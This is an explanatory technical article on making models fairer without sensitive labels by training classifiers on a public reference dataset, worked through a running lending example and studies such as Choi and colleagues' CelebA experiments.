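# Estimating group membership from a public reference dataset to make models fairer without sensitive labels

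## Why group labels are missing and how reference data can stand in for them

Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether machine learning models treat groups of people differently, and how to change them if they do. A group is everyone who shares the same value of a sensitive attribute, such as sex, race or age, or the same combination of values if there are several attributes. Most fairness methods assume that every training record is labelled with the person's group, but these labels are very often missing. One workaround is to train a binary classifier (a model that sorts records into two classes) on a reference dataset, which is a smaller public dataset whose make-up the analyst knows, and use the classifier's output in place of the missing labels.

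Suppose a lender holds private records on 10,000 past borrowers and wants to train a model that predicts who will repay. Of these borrowers, 9,000 belong to group A and 1,000 to group B, but the records don't include anyone's group. The lender also has 1,000 public reference records, 500 from each group. Later sections reuse this example.

### How a small group can lose out in training

Standard training, or empirical risk minimization, adjusts a model to make its average error over all the training records as small as possible. Every record counts the same in that average, so each group's pull on the model equals its share of the records. For the lender:

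average error = 0.9 × (error rate in A) + 0.1 × (error rate in B)

Suppose one change to the model would cut A's error rate by 1 percentage point, another would cut B's by 8 points, and the model has the capacity for only one. The first change would prevent 90 wrong predictions and the second would prevent 80. Training therefore favors the first, and B's error rate stays 8 points higher than it could be.

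In *BRIDGE the Gap*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) derived the same split for automated test scoring and measured its effect on a California science test. English learners wrote about 14% of the answers, and their top-scoring answers made up less than 1% of the total. Human graders' scores already showed a gap in top marks between English learners and other students. On each of five test questions, a scoring model trained on a small sample widened that gap by about one percentage point, or 3.4 to 9.0% of its original size. Duplicating the few top-scoring answers by English learners, so that they counted for more, did little on most questions and widened the gap on two.

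Underrepresenting a group does not always do this kind of damage. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) removed the disadvantaged group from the training data in stages, for eight pairings of a dataset with a sensitive attribute, and tested the models on unaltered data. They measured the gap between groups in the true-positive rate, the share of people with the good outcome whom the model correctly identifies. Even with the disadvantaged group entirely removed, the gap did not change significantly in five of the eight cases. It grew from 0.08 to 0.21 for women in a census dataset on income, grew slightly in a set of chest X-rays, and shrank in the remaining case. Wrong outcome labels did more harm. When the researchers kept every woman in the income data but flipped a fifth of their positive outcome labels to negative, the gap again reached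 0.21.

Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, offer an explanation for why models do worse on some groups that are scarce in their training data but not on others. They took pretrained models and trained them further on data in which a given group made up anywhere from 0% to 100%. A chest X-ray model did equally well on older patients whether or not the added data included any. A skin-lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if it had trained on none of them. They hypothesize that data from one group helps another if the two are close together in the model's internal representation, but that groups far apart each need their own data. They prove a version of this only for further training that changes just the model's last layer.

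So the lender cannot assume that B's small share is the problem, or that giving B more weight will solve it. To find out, the lender needs test records with group labels.

### Two definitions of fair decisions

Demographic parity requires that all groups receive positive decisions at the same rate. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed equalized odds, which instead requires all groups to have the same true-positive and false-positive rates. In lending, the false-positive rate is the share of would-be defaulters whom the model approves. Equal opportunity, a weaker version of equalized odds, requires only equal true-positive rates.

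The two conditions can disagree about the same model. Here is what one might do with the lender's 10,000 past borrowers:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowers | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Repaid | 4,500 | 300 |
| Repaid, and the model approves | 3,600 (80%) | 240 (80%) |
| Defaulted | 4,500 | 700 |
| Defaulted, and the model approves | 900 (20%) | 140 (20%) |
| All approvals | 4,500 (50%) | 380 (38%) |

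The model satisfies equalized odds because, in both groups, it approves 80% of the people who repay and 20% of those who default. It fails demographic parity by 12 points because fewer people in B repaid. The lender could reach parity by approving 120 more people from B, even if all 120 went on to default. Hardt and colleagues object to parity partly for this reason. They also object that it rules out a perfect model, which would approve exactly the people who repay, 50% of A and 30% of B.

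Equalized odds treats the recorded outcomes as correct. If past loan officers were quicker to label B borrowers as defaulters than A borrowers, a model could match the table's 80% and 20% and still repeat that bias. Demographic parity does not use the outcomes, so it works better when people don't trust them.

### Why the usual remedies need the label

Reweighting gives some records more weight than others during training. If the lender counts each B record 5 times and each A record 0.56 times, the two groups have equal total weight. A change that prevents 80 errors in B then reduces the weighted error count by 400, while a change that prevents 90 errors in A reduces it by only about 50. But to apply these weights, the lender has to know which records belong to which group.

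A different remedy builds the fairness condition into training. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (2018) writes demographic parity as one equation per group, which sets the average decision within the group equal to the average decision overall. Equalized odds takes two equations per group, one for people with the good outcome and one for people with the bad outcome. Each equation uses an average over members of a group, which can't be computed without group labels.

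Adjusting thresholds changes the score a person needs for approval without changing the trained model. Hardt and colleagues show how to pick the best cut-offs for each group from past scores, outcomes and group labels. This remedy requires the most group information, because the lender must also know each new applicant's group when making a decision, whereas reweighting needs group labels only during training.

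Deleting the sensitive attribute from the data doesn't avoid any of this. Other features often carry the same information, which Hardt and colleagues call redundant encoding, and a model can infer the group from them.

### Why nobody has the labels

For *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand* (2020), Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues interviewed 38 practitioners from 26 organizations, most of them technology companies. Almost all described access to demographic data as a significant barrier to fairness work. Companies that collected their own data nearly always had data on age and gender, but few practitioners outside employment, health care and parts of finance had data on race. "Every time we do one of these assessments, people ask, 'Where's race?'" said a product manager in social media.

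Group labels are missing partly because of the law. Privacy rules restrict the collection of certain categories, and US lenders are generally barred from collecting race for credit products other than mortgages. Much of the rest is due to corporate caution. Legal teams weigh the benefit of testing for bias against the risk that the results surface in a lawsuit, and a company that finds a disparity without a plan to fix it may be worse off legally than one that never tested. Managers also worry that asking about race would look bad for a company that people already distrust with their data.

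People also often decline to say which groups they belong to. One participant from US finance described optional surveys with response rates so low that the firm used the answers only to check estimates from other sources. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, cites a figure of 14% for teenage users who share complete profiles on Meta. In many cases, nobody asked. Firms that build models for other businesses may never see individual records, and a platform with millions of existing users would have to interrupt all of them to ask.

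Participants from US financial institutions told Andrus and colleagues that they already estimate race with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines surname and place of residence with census tables. Compliance staff test finished models with these estimates, which the engineers who build the models never see. Other organizations rarely used such estimates, and a participant who worked in hiring firmly opposed them.

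### Two classifiers with different jobs

Reference data can make up for missing group labels through either of two classifiers. The two are easy to confuse because people often train both in the same project.

The lender pools the reference and private records, marks each with the dataset it came from, and trains a dataset classifier to tell them apart. No record needs a group label. The lender only has to know that the reference set is half A and half B. Since B makes up half of the reference set and a tenth of the private one, the classifier will give a private record with features typical of B a higher probability than most of being a reference record. A short formula converts that probability into an importance weight, the ratio of how common such records are in the reference data to how common they are in the private data. In the ideal case, where the features fully reveal the group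 and the datasets differ only in their mix of groups, every B record gets a weight of 5 (50% against 10%) and every A record gets 0.56 (50% against 90%), the same weights the lender would have chosen if it knew every record's group.

The output is a weight rather than a group label. The lender can use the weights directly for reweighting, but not to fill in the table above, write an equation for B's approval rate or set a separate threshold for B. The weights also reflect any difference between the two datasets. If the reference borrowers are older, older private borrowers get higher weights whatever their group. Some of the practitioners whom Andrus and colleagues interviewed thought that inference about a whole dataset might avoid part of the objection to classifying individuals. Weights only partly do so, because a weight close to 5 reveals a borrower's group almost as clearly as a label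 would.

An attribute classifier learns to predict the group itself. Each reference record needs a group label, and the classifier can use only features that also appear in the private records. The lender trains it on the 500 labelled records from each group, then applies it to the 10,000 private records. This gives each private record a proxy label, which is either a predicted group or a probability of group membership. The lender can use these labels to estimate every rate in the table and try all three remedies.

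How well this works depends on how accurately the other features predict the sensitive attribute, so redundant encoding becomes an advantage here. Ceccon and colleagues trained classifiers to make this prediction and scored them by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random member of a group above a random non-member (0.5 is chance). The scores ranged from 0.68, for ethnicity in an employment dataset, to 0.998, for gender in chest X-rays. But the researchers trained and tested each classifier on data from the same source, and it is harder to train one on a public dataset and apply it to a private one.

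Even if a proxy label is each person's most probable group, a model's predictions can be statistically independent of that label and still depend on the person's true group, as *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) proves by counterexample. Some methods try to reduce this problem by using only confident guesses. Wang and colleagues describe two of them. FairDSR applies its fairness constraints only to records whose predicted group has low uncertainty, and CGL assigns a random group to the uncertain records.

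Choi, Grover and colleagues (2020) trained both classifiers in *Fair Generative Modeling via Weak Supervision*. They wanted an image generator that produced women's and men's faces in equal numbers, and they had a large, unbalanced collection of photographs and an unlabelled reference set. They used the dataset classifier to calculate the weights for training, and the attribute classifier only afterwards, to count the women and men among the generated faces.

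*PFGuard* (Kim, Roh and colleagues, 2024) then applied the dataset classifier to training under differential privacy, as an extension of a method that otherwise uses group labels. Differential privacy is a guarantee about how much a published result can reveal about any one person. If the lender trained its model twice, with one borrower's record changed the second time, the two runs would have almost the same chance of producing any given model, so a person who studied the published model would learn very little about what that record contained. Developers achieve this by capping the influence of each record and adding random noise. A number called epsilon sets the strength of the guarantee, and a smaller epsilon means a stronger guarantee but usually a somewhat less accurate model. The guarantee does not hide general patterns, so a differentially private model could still reveal that borrowers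 in B default more often. It is also hard to combine with reweighting, because a weight of 5 raises the influence of the records that stand out most, and the privacy cap lowers it again.

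## Choosing and checking the reference dataset

The weights of 5 and 0.56 are based on the assumption that the reference and private datasets differ only in their mix of groups. This is seldom close to true for public datasets, because other people collected them from other populations for other purposes. So the lender has to find out what else differs before it trusts any weights.

### Four conditions

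Within each group, the reference records must look like the private ones. Choi and colleagues write this as

p_ref(x | z) = p_private(x | z) for every group z,

where x stands for a record's features. Once the group is fixed, in other words, the features must follow the same distribution in both datasets. Choi and colleagues could count on this because they cut both of their datasets from a single collection of celebrity photographs. The lender has no such luck. Suppose high earners make up 80% of B in the reference data but only 20% of B in the private data. A high earner in B then gets a weight of 20 (40% of reference records against 2% of private ones), and everyone else in B gets 1.25 (10% against 8%). B's average weight is still 5, so nothing looks wrong at the level of the group. But 200 high earners carry four fifths of B's weight, and the model learns about B mostly from them.

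The reference set must also cover the same kinds of record as the private data. If it has no self-employed borrowers, every self-employed borrower in the private data gets a weight near zero, whatever their group, and the model trains almost as if they had been left out.

Group names must mean the same thing in both datasets. Khan and Fu (2021), in *One Label, One Billion Faces*, took four face datasets that all sort people into Black, White, East Asian and South Asian, and trained a classifier on each. One classifier matched 90% of the labels on new faces from its own dataset but only 64% of the labels in another. To test whether small samples explained the gap, they split each dataset into thirds and trained a classifier on each third. In three of the four datasets, these classifiers agreed with one another more than classifiers trained on different full datasets did. Khan and Fu conclude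 that the datasets follow conflicting rules about race. Image processing specific to each dataset could also explain some of the agreement, though they aligned and rescaled all the faces to reduce this effect.

Part of the conflict is about who assigns the labels. *Towards Reliable Assessments of Demographic Disparities in Multi-Label Image Classifiers* (2023) distinguishes labels people give themselves from labels based on how an outsider perceives them. If the worry is that loan officers treated people according to how they looked, perceived race may be the better measure. A lender that reports on self-identified race needs self-identified reference labels.

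The reference set must not contain any private records. A record in both datasets is labeled as coming from each, and a classifier flexible enough to memorize it will give it a weight of 10 (one record in 1,000 against one in 10,000), even if the person belongs to A. The copy also gives the record a second way to affect the model. This can break the differential privacy guarantee in Kim and colleagues' method, which requires each private record to affect only one of many models trained on separate slices of the data.

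### The mix of groups is a choice

The weights shift the private data toward the composition of the reference set, so choosing that composition sets the target. Suppose again that the model can make only one of two changes. The change for A still prevents 90 errors, but the change for B now prevents only 20. The table shows how much each change is worth in training under three reference sets.

| Reference mix (A/B) | Weight of A | Weight of B | Weighted errors prevented in A | Weighted errors prevented in B |
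|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 0.56 | 5 | 50 | 100 |
| 80/20 | 0.89 | 2 | 80 | 40 |
| 90/10 | 1 | 1 | 90 | 20 |

If the region's population is 80% A and 20% B, a reference set with the same proportions still doubles B's weight, but training leads to the change that helps A. With a 50/50 reference set, training leads to the change that helps B.

Choi and colleagues and Kim and colleagues both aim for equal shares in their main experiments. Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Internal Data*, keep the census mix instead, because they want to judge a model on the population it will serve. Equal shares make sense if the lender wants each group's error rate to count the same regardless of size, but they are hard to justify when there are many small groups. With ten groups, a group of 10 people among the 10,000 borrowers would get a weight of 100, so those 10 people would account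 for a tenth of the total training weight.

Matching a population makes sense if the lender wants to correct a flaw in how it found its customers, but the lender then has to say which population. If past loan officers turned away good applicants from B, the borrowers are a poor guide and the applicants a better one. If people in B didn't bother to apply, the applicants are a poor guide too. Choi and colleagues concede in a footnote that a dataset without bias may not exist.

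Someone at the lender should choose the group mix of the reference dataset and write down the reason, because otherwise the lender is using whatever mix the dataset's compilers chose. If the reference records have group labels, the lender can sample them to get any mix. No target mix guarantees demographic parity or equalized odds, because the weights change how much each group counts in training but don't constrain the model's decisions.

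### Where reference data comes from

Census tables come closest to covering everyone and are the natural source for a population target. However, the 2020 US census undercounted Black, Hispanic and Native American residents and overcounted white and Asian ones. The tables also give only counts, such as the number of people of each ethnicity in each occupation, but a dataset classifier needs individual records. Ramineni and colleagues work around this by linking a bank's data to census data through a variable that both contain, such as occupation. If the mix of occupations differs between the two, they keep the census mix and take the pattern of savings within each occupation from the bank. This assumes that the bank's customers save like other people in the same occupation, which is the within-group condition with occupations in place of groups.

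Voter files contain individual records. Several southern US states, including Florida, Georgia and North Carolina, ask for race on the registration form, so their files pair self-reported race with names and addresses. These files suit methods such as BISG, but they don't include income or repayment data. They also leave out non-citizens, children and everyone else who never registered, and registered voters tend to be older than other adults.

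For photographs, the usual choice is a balanced face dataset. *FairFace* (Kärkkäinen and Joo, 2019) contains 108,501 faces, mostly from the photo-sharing site Flickr, in seven race categories of similar size. Three crowd workers judged each person's race. If all three disagreed, three more tried, and if they couldn't agree either, the researchers discarded the face. The dataset therefore has few people whose race is hard for strangers to judge. The researchers also dropped the Native American and Pacific Islander categories because they found very few examples.

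Balancing FairFace by race also skewed it geographically. Once the researchers had enough White faces, they stopped sampling from the United States and Europe and kept collecting elsewhere. So a Black or Asian person in FairFace is less likely to be American or European than one drawn uniformly at random from Flickr. This gives a US company reason to doubt that the within-group condition holds for the groups it wants to study.

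Voluntary surveys, such as the one LinkedIn runs for its members, can produce self-reported labels for a company's own customers, but groups may respond at different rates. If 20% of the lender's A borrowers respond and 5% of its B borrowers do, the survey contains 1,800 people from A and 50 from B. B's share is then 2.7%, and a lender that used the responses without adjustment would give B a weight of 0.27, when the aim was to raise B's weight. Resampling corrects the shares, but the 50 who answered may still trust the lender more, or have had better experiences with it, than the 950 who didn't. The respondents' records are also part of the lender's private data, so the lender must remove them from the training data if it uses them as a reference set.

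Paying volunteers avoids some of these problems but creates others. *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025) describes a Sony AI dataset of 10,318 photographs of 1,981 consenting people, who reported their own ancestry, age and pronouns. Participants had to pass a short English test, and residents of mainland China and four US states, including California and Texas, could not take part. Sony aimed for equal numbers in 50 combinations of age, pronouns and ancestry, but ended up with too many young people and too few older ones. The terms of use forbid training models on the photographs, except for methods that detect or reduce bias. That exception probably covers training a dataset classifier, but it is less clear that it covers adding the photographs to a generator's training data, as Choi and colleagues did with their reference images.

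### When the classifier learns the camera

Suppose the lender's 10,000 private records are photographs, 500 from studio cameras and 9,500 from phones, and all 1,000 reference photographs come from studio cameras. Camera type separates the two datasets far better than group does, so a dataset classifier is likely to learn camera type first. If it uses nothing else, every private phone photograph gets a weight of 0, and every private studio photograph gets a weight of 20, because studio photographs make up 100% of the reference data and 5% of the private data.

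The effect on B depends on how common studio cameras are in each group. If they are equally common in both, 450 of the 500 studio photographs show people from A and 50 show people from B. B then keeps its original 10% of the total weight, so the weights do not correct the imbalance, and the model now trains on a twentieth of the data. If only 10 of the 500 show someone from B, its share falls to 2%, which is worse than no weighting. Even if the classifier detected both camera and group, B's half of the weight would all fall on those few photographs.

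Classifiers can learn to recognize which dataset an image came from. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, trained a model to identify the source of an image among three large web collections. It was right 84.7% of the time, compared with 45.4% for twenty human experts and 33% for guessing. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, traced much of the model's advantage to image size. The three collections have different typical sizes, and resizing every image to the same size leaves faint traces of the original size. Saleknia and Sabokrou trained three models on the same task and showed them computer-generated textures with no content. When the textures were 100 pixels wide, a size common in one collection, the models assigned 75 to 83% of them to that collection. At 640 pixels, about half went to the collection where that size is common, so the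 cue was weaker.

Photographs also carry traces of the camera that took them. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (2025), Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues studied 47 image encoders, which are models that turn a picture into a list of numbers for other models to use. They blanked out 95% of each photograph to hide its subject, then tried to identify the camera's manufacturer from the encoder's output. With encoders trained to match images to captions, accuracy was always above 20% and sometimes above 30%, compared with 11% for guessing among the nine manufacturers. Medical images carry similar traces. *Name that manufacturer* (2020), a study of how the make of scanner biases models trained on head scans, cites a classifier that identified which of four brain-imaging studies a scan came from with 66% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing. In a lender's tables, the equivalent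 might be incomes rounded to the nearest thousand in one dataset but not in the other.

### Testing within each group

To check for this, the lender draws 1,000 private records at random and finds out each person's group by the same method that produced the reference labels. It should get about 900 people from A and 100 from B. Kim and colleagues suggest labelling a random subset like this to estimate group shares. Kenfack, Kahou and Aïvodji (2023), who introduced FairDSR in *Fairness Under Demographic Scarce Regime*, also need a small sample with both outcomes and groups to measure a finished model's true disparities, so the lender can use the labels again for that.

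The group shares give a quick first check. If group B makes up 50% of the reference dataset and 10% of the private one, and the datasets differ in no other way, a classifier can do no better than label everyone in B as reference and everyone in A as private. On equal numbers of records from each dataset, it would get 50% of the reference records and 90% of the private ones right, or 70% overall. A classifier that scores 85% must be using something besides group. A score below 70% doesn't rule out other differences, because the classifier might be picking up a difference in cameras but using it poorly.

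The main test takes one group at a time:

1. Mix the 100 labelled private records from B with 100 reference records from B, and mark each with the dataset it came from.
2. Train a classifier on four fifths of them to tell the datasets apart, with the same features and the same type of model as the planned dataset classifier. Predict the remaining fifth, and rotate until every record has a prediction.
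3. Shuffle the marks at random and repeat step 2 a few hundred times, to see what accuracy luck alone produces. With 200 predictions it will usually fall somewhere around 43 to 57%.
4. Do the same for A.

The classifier has to be trained on each group separately, because one trained on both groups together should be able to tell the datasets apart by their different proportions of each group. Within group B, the classifier can't use this difference, so if it still gets 70% right, the reference people in B differ from the lender's own.

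Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because with 100 records on each side the test catches only large differences. The real dataset classifier will train on 11,000 records and can use smaller ones. More labels help, but finding each additional person from B takes about ten random draws.

### When the test finds a difference

The lender should first find out what information the classifier is using. With tabular data, it can leave out one feature at a time and see which omissions reduce accuracy. With photographs, it can blank out the faces, as Ramos and colleagues blanked out most of each image, and see whether the classifier still succeeds.

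If the cue has nothing to do with the people, the lender can try to remove it by processing both datasets identically, though this usually helps only in part. When Saleknia and Sabokrou shrank every image to 112 pixels and enlarged it again to 224, accuracy at identifying an image's collection fell from 84–87% to 68–72%, still twice the rate of guessing. Switching encoders may also help. Ramos and colleagues found that encoders trained on images alone, with no labels or captions, generally kept the fewest traces of processing. But in Saleknia and Sabokrou's tests, a simple classifier on the output of one such encoder, DINOv2, still identified the right collection 67% of the time.

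Saleknia and Sabokrou argue that the collections barely differ in content, because clustering the same DINOv2 output without using the dataset names matched the true sources only 47% of the time. That shouldn't reassure the lender much, because clustering finds the largest divisions among the images, while a dataset classifier will use even small differences that help.

Matching is the better remedy when the cue is known. *Name that manufacturer* recommends balancing the sources of bias across the dataset. The lender could keep only reference photographs from cameras that its customers also use, in the same proportions within each group. FHIBE makes this possible because it records the make and model of each camera. The same approach works for income, using the labelled private sample to find the distribution of B's incomes. Matching shrinks the reference set, although Kim and colleagues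 got balanced results on images of digits with a set 1 to 10% the size of the training data. After matching, the lender should run the test again.

If no public dataset passes, the lender can use its own labelled records as the reference set, with 100 people from each group. These records meet the within-group condition because they come from the lender's own data, as Choi and colleagues' reference set met it by construction. But they aren't public, so the lender must remove them from the training data, and any privacy guarantee must cover them too.

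## Training a classifier to tell reference records from private ones

Once a reference set passes the tests within each group, the lender can train the dataset classifier and turn its probabilities into importance weights. Later work on diffusion models builds on Choi and colleagues' 2020 version of this method.

### From a probability to a weight

For a record with features x, the classifier outputs c(x), the probability that the record is one of the 1,000 reference records and not one of the 10,000 private ones. If the classifier is as good as it can be, c(x) equals the share of reference records among all pooled records with those features:

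c(x) = 1,000 × p_ref(x) / (1,000 × p_ref(x) + 10,000 × p_private(x))

Here p_ref(x) and p_private(x) are the densities, which measure how common those features are in each dataset. Dividing c(x) by 1 − c(x) gives the odds that the record is a reference record, and the denominators cancel:

c(x) / (1 − c(x)) = (1/10) × p_ref(x) / p_private(x)

The importance weight is the ratio at the end of this line, so

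w(x) = γ × c(x) / (1 − c(x))

where γ (gamma) is the number of private records divided by the number of reference records, 10 in this case. The lender never has to estimate either density by itself, which would be very hard for something like a photograph. As *Learning density ratios in causal inference using Bregman-Riesz regression* (2025) points out, this also means that people can estimate the ratio with ordinary classification software.

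In the ideal case, where the features fully reveal each borrower's group, the best possible classifier gives these results:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reference records | 500 | 500 |
| Private records | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Probability c | 500/9,500 = 0.053 | 500/1,500 = 0.333 |
| Odds c/(1 − c) | 0.056 | 0.5 |
| Weight (10 × odds) | 0.556 | 5 |

No record gets a probability above 0.5, so software that uses 0.5 as its cut-off would classify all 11,000 records as private and be right 91% of the time. The classifier still works, because the weights come from the probabilities, and these are exactly right. But the output is not a group label. A borrower who certainly belongs to B gets a probability of only one third, because two thirds of the pooled records from B are private.

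The value of γ depends on the mix of records used in training. Choi and colleagues found that simple training led their classifier to assign every image to the larger dataset, so they put equal numbers from each dataset into every training batch, which makes γ equal to 1. The lender's classifier would then give B records a probability of 0.833 and A records 0.357, and the weights would still be 5 and 0.556. A cut-off of 0.5 would happen to separate the groups, but it only marks the point where a record is equally common in both datasets. If the reference set had the same 90/10 mix as the private data, every record would get a probability of 0.5.

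A lender that trained on equal batches and still multiplied by 10 would get weights of 50 and 5.56. *Simulation-Based Inference and Unbinned Asimov Construction with Hybrid Neural Density Estimation* (2026) gives the general rule of correcting the odds for the class proportions used in training.

### Training on the weighted records

Choi and colleagues' procedure has two phases. In the first, they train the dataset classifier, calculate a weight for every record in the large dataset, and give every reference record a weight of 1. In the second, they pool the two datasets, draw batches at random, multiply each record's error by its weight, and update the model to reduce the weighted average. Their model was an image generator, but the second phase works for any model that learns by reducing an average error over records, including one that predicts repayment.

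For the lender, the 1,000 private records from B have a total weight of 5,000, and so do the 9,000 from A. The reference records add 500 to each group's total, so the split stays 50/50. The lender can add them only if they include the outcome, repayment, which public datasets often lack.

Uneven weights make the trained model vary more from one sample of borrowers to another than equal weights would. A common rule of thumb estimates how many equally weighted records a weighted dataset is equivalent to by dividing the squared sum of the weights by the sum of their squares. For the lender's 10,000 private records, this comes to about 3,600. One way to limit the extra variation is to raise each weight to a power below 1, which makes the weights more even. With a power of 0.5, B's weight falls from 5 to 2.24 and A's rises from 0.556 to 0.745, so a B record counts 3 times as much as an A record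 instead of 9 times. Choi and colleagues tried powers of 0.5, 1 and 1.5. They also suggest normalizing the weights within each batch if the errors become too variable, though they did not have this problem.

### Checking the probabilities

A classifier can be accurate and still produce bad weights, because the weight depends on the exact probability. If the lender's classifier gave B records a probability of 0.5 instead of 0.333, their weight would double to 10. Small errors matter more at high probabilities, where 0.99 gives a weight of 990 and 0.999 gives 9,990.

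Choi and colleagues therefore check that the classifier is calibrated, using records held out of training. Of the held-out records that the classifier gives a probability near 0.3 of being reference records, about 30% should be reference records. If the check fails, they recommend a standard correction such as Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to convert the classifier's scores into better probabilities. Most of their classifiers passed without it. The held-out records need the same mix of the two datasets as the training batches, or a good classifier will fail the check.

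Passing the calibration check is necessary but not sufficient for accurate weights, as Choi and colleagues note. A classifier that ignored the features and gave every record a probability of 1/11 would be perfectly calibrated, since 1 in 11 of the pooled records is a reference record. Every weight would then be 1, so the weighting would have no effect.

*Simulation-Based Inference and Unbinned Asimov Construction* lists two further checks, closure and stability. To check closure, the lender applies the weights to the private records and sees whether their incomes, ages and other features now match the reference set. To check stability, the lender trains several classifiers and compares the weights they produce.

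### What the weights balance

Real features seldom reveal each person's group fully. To see what happens then, suppose the within-group condition still holds, so that p(x | z) is the same in both datasets. The reference density is then a sum over the groups:

w(x) = Σ_z p_ref(z) × p(x | z) / p_private(x)

Bayes' theorem lets us replace p(x | z) with P_private(z | x) × p_private(x) / p_private(z). The density p_private(x) then cancels, which leaves

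w(x) = Σ_z [p_ref(z) / p_private(z)] × P_private(z | x)

The term in square brackets is the group's own weight. So a record's weight is an average of the group weights, in which each group counts in proportion to the probability that a private record with those features belongs to it. For the lender,

w(x) = 5 × P(B | x) + 0.556 × P(A | x)

Suppose the only feature is whether a borrower lives north or south of a river, and that 80% of B and 20% of A live in the north. The private data then has 800 people from B and 1,800 from A in the north, so a northern borrower has a 31% chance of belonging to B and gets a weight of 1.92. A southern borrower has a 3% chance and gets a weight of 0.68. After weighting, B makes up only 17% of the total weight. The table shows how this share depends on how well the feature separates the groups.

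| Share of B in the north | Share of A in the north | Weight in the north | Weight in the south | B's share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1 | 1 | 10% |
| 80% | 20% | 1.92 | 0.68 | 17% |
| 95% | 5% | 3.57 | 0.58 | 34% |
| 99% | 1% | 4.63 | 0.56 | 46% |
| 100% | 0% | 5 | 0.56 | 50% |

The weights always balance the feature, so the north ends up with half of the weight in every row, as in the reference set. But they balance the groups only when the feature determines the group, because everyone in the north gets the same weight and weighting can't change the mix of groups there. In the second row, B makes up 80% of the northerners in the reference set but 31% of those in the private data, both before and after weighting. Adding more features helps, but people from different groups with identical features still get the same weight.

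In their theorem about the ideal classifier, Choi and colleagues rule this problem out by assuming that the groups have disjoint supports, which means that no set of features can occur in more than one group. Each probability P(z | x) is then 0 or 1, and every record gets exactly its group's weight.

The assumption is more reasonable for image generators than for lenders. If a generator learns to match the reference images, any trait a viewer can judge from an image will appear in the right proportion. But the features a lender uses may not indicate a person's group at all.

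Weights based on x also leave the relationship between features and outcomes unchanged. If people from B in the north repay more often than people from A with the same features, a model trained on the weighted data will still learn the north's repayment rate mostly from people in A. The lender could avoid part of this problem by adding repayment to the classifier's features, but only if the reference set includes it.

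### The CelebA experiments

Choi and colleagues took their celebrity photographs from CelebA, which has 40 labelled attributes. They used the labels only to build the datasets and evaluate the results. In two settings, the large dataset was 90% or 80% women and the reference set was half women. In a third, they defined four groups by gender and whether the person had black hair. The groups made up 43.7%, 41.5%, 8.5% and 6.3% of the large dataset and a quarter each of the reference set. The reference set ranged from 10% to 100% of the size of the large dataset.

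They first compared the classifier's loss with the lowest loss that their theorem allows. The loss is the average of −log(probability given to the record's true source). Calculating the optimum takes only the group shares. The 90% setting has the same proportions as the lender's data, and with equal numbers from each dataset the optimum is

½ × [0.5 × −log(0.833) + 0.5 × −log(0.357) + 0.1 × −log(0.167) + 0.9 × −log(0.643)] = 0.591

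The terms cover reference records from B and A, then private records from B and A. A classifier that always guessed 0.5 would have a loss of 0.693. The table compares the losses for the largest reference set. It also gives the reduction in bias, averaged over all reference set sizes, compared with a generator trained on both datasets with equal weights.

| Setting | Optimal loss | Classifier's loss | Share of the possible gain over guessing | Reduction in bias |
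|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% women | 0.591 | 0.605 | 86% | 49.3% |
| 80% women | 0.642 | 0.650 | 84% | 23.9% |
| Four groups | 0.619 | 0.654 | 53% | 32.5% |

Choi and colleagues describe the losses as very close to the optimum. That is reasonable for the first two settings, but with four groups the classifier achieved only about half of the possible improvement over guessing. A loss above the optimum can mean that the classifier needs more training or that the features don't fully reveal the group. A held-out loss clearly below the optimum would suggest that the classifier is using some difference between the datasets other than group.

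They measured bias as the distance between the group shares in the generated images and in the reference set. Among 100 faces from the weighted generator in the 90% setting, 52 were women, compared with 67 from a generator trained without weights. Image quality was slightly lower with the weights. Training on the reference set alone produced no recognizable faces. They also tried giving the generator each image's source as an extra input. Weighting outperformed this method by 25.0% and 12.2% in the two gender settings, but by only 4.4% with four groups.

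The method worked best where the group was plainly visible. In a dataset of computer-generated scenes with too many red floors and too few blue ones, the weights reduced the bias measure from 0.468 to 0.002.

Choi and colleagues also added generated faces to the training data of a classifier that predicts whether a person is labelled attractive. When the faces came from the weighted generator instead of the unweighted one, the classifier's distance from demographic parity between women and men fell from 0.032 to 0.002, but its accuracy also fell, from 79% to 75%.

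These results call for caution because the attribute classifier that counted the women and men may make more mistakes on generated faces than on real ones. The weighted generator also learned to produce more men from a small number of photographs, and Choi and colleagues warn that this reduces other kinds of variation among the images.

### When the datasets are too easy to tell apart

The weights become unreliable when a classifier can separate the two datasets almost perfectly. Suppose the classifier should give a reference record a probability of 0.999, which corresponds to a weight of 9,990. If it gives 0.999999 instead, the weight rises to about 10 million, but the loss changes by only 0.001, so training does almost nothing to correct the error.

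Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020), in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*, call this the density chasm. They measure the gap between two datasets by the KL divergence, the average of log(p/q) over records from p, where p and q are the two densities. In their experiments, classifiers usually gave good ratios when the divergence was below about 20 nats (units of the natural logarithm) and often very bad ones above it. In a test with two bell curves of very different widths and 10,000 samples from each, the estimate was far from the truth even though the classifier had only one parameter to learn. Exponential increases in the sample size reduced the error only linearly.

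*Featurized Density Ratio Estimation* (2021) describes a similar case, in which two bell curves are so far apart that their samples don't overlap. Logistic regression can then always reduce its loss by making its slope steeper, so the estimated slope goes to infinity while the true one is finite.

An imbalance between groups alone is not enough to cause this. The lender's reference and private data would be about 0.5 nats apart if they differed only in their mix of groups. Differences such as camera type can widen this gap far more, which is another reason to remove them before training.

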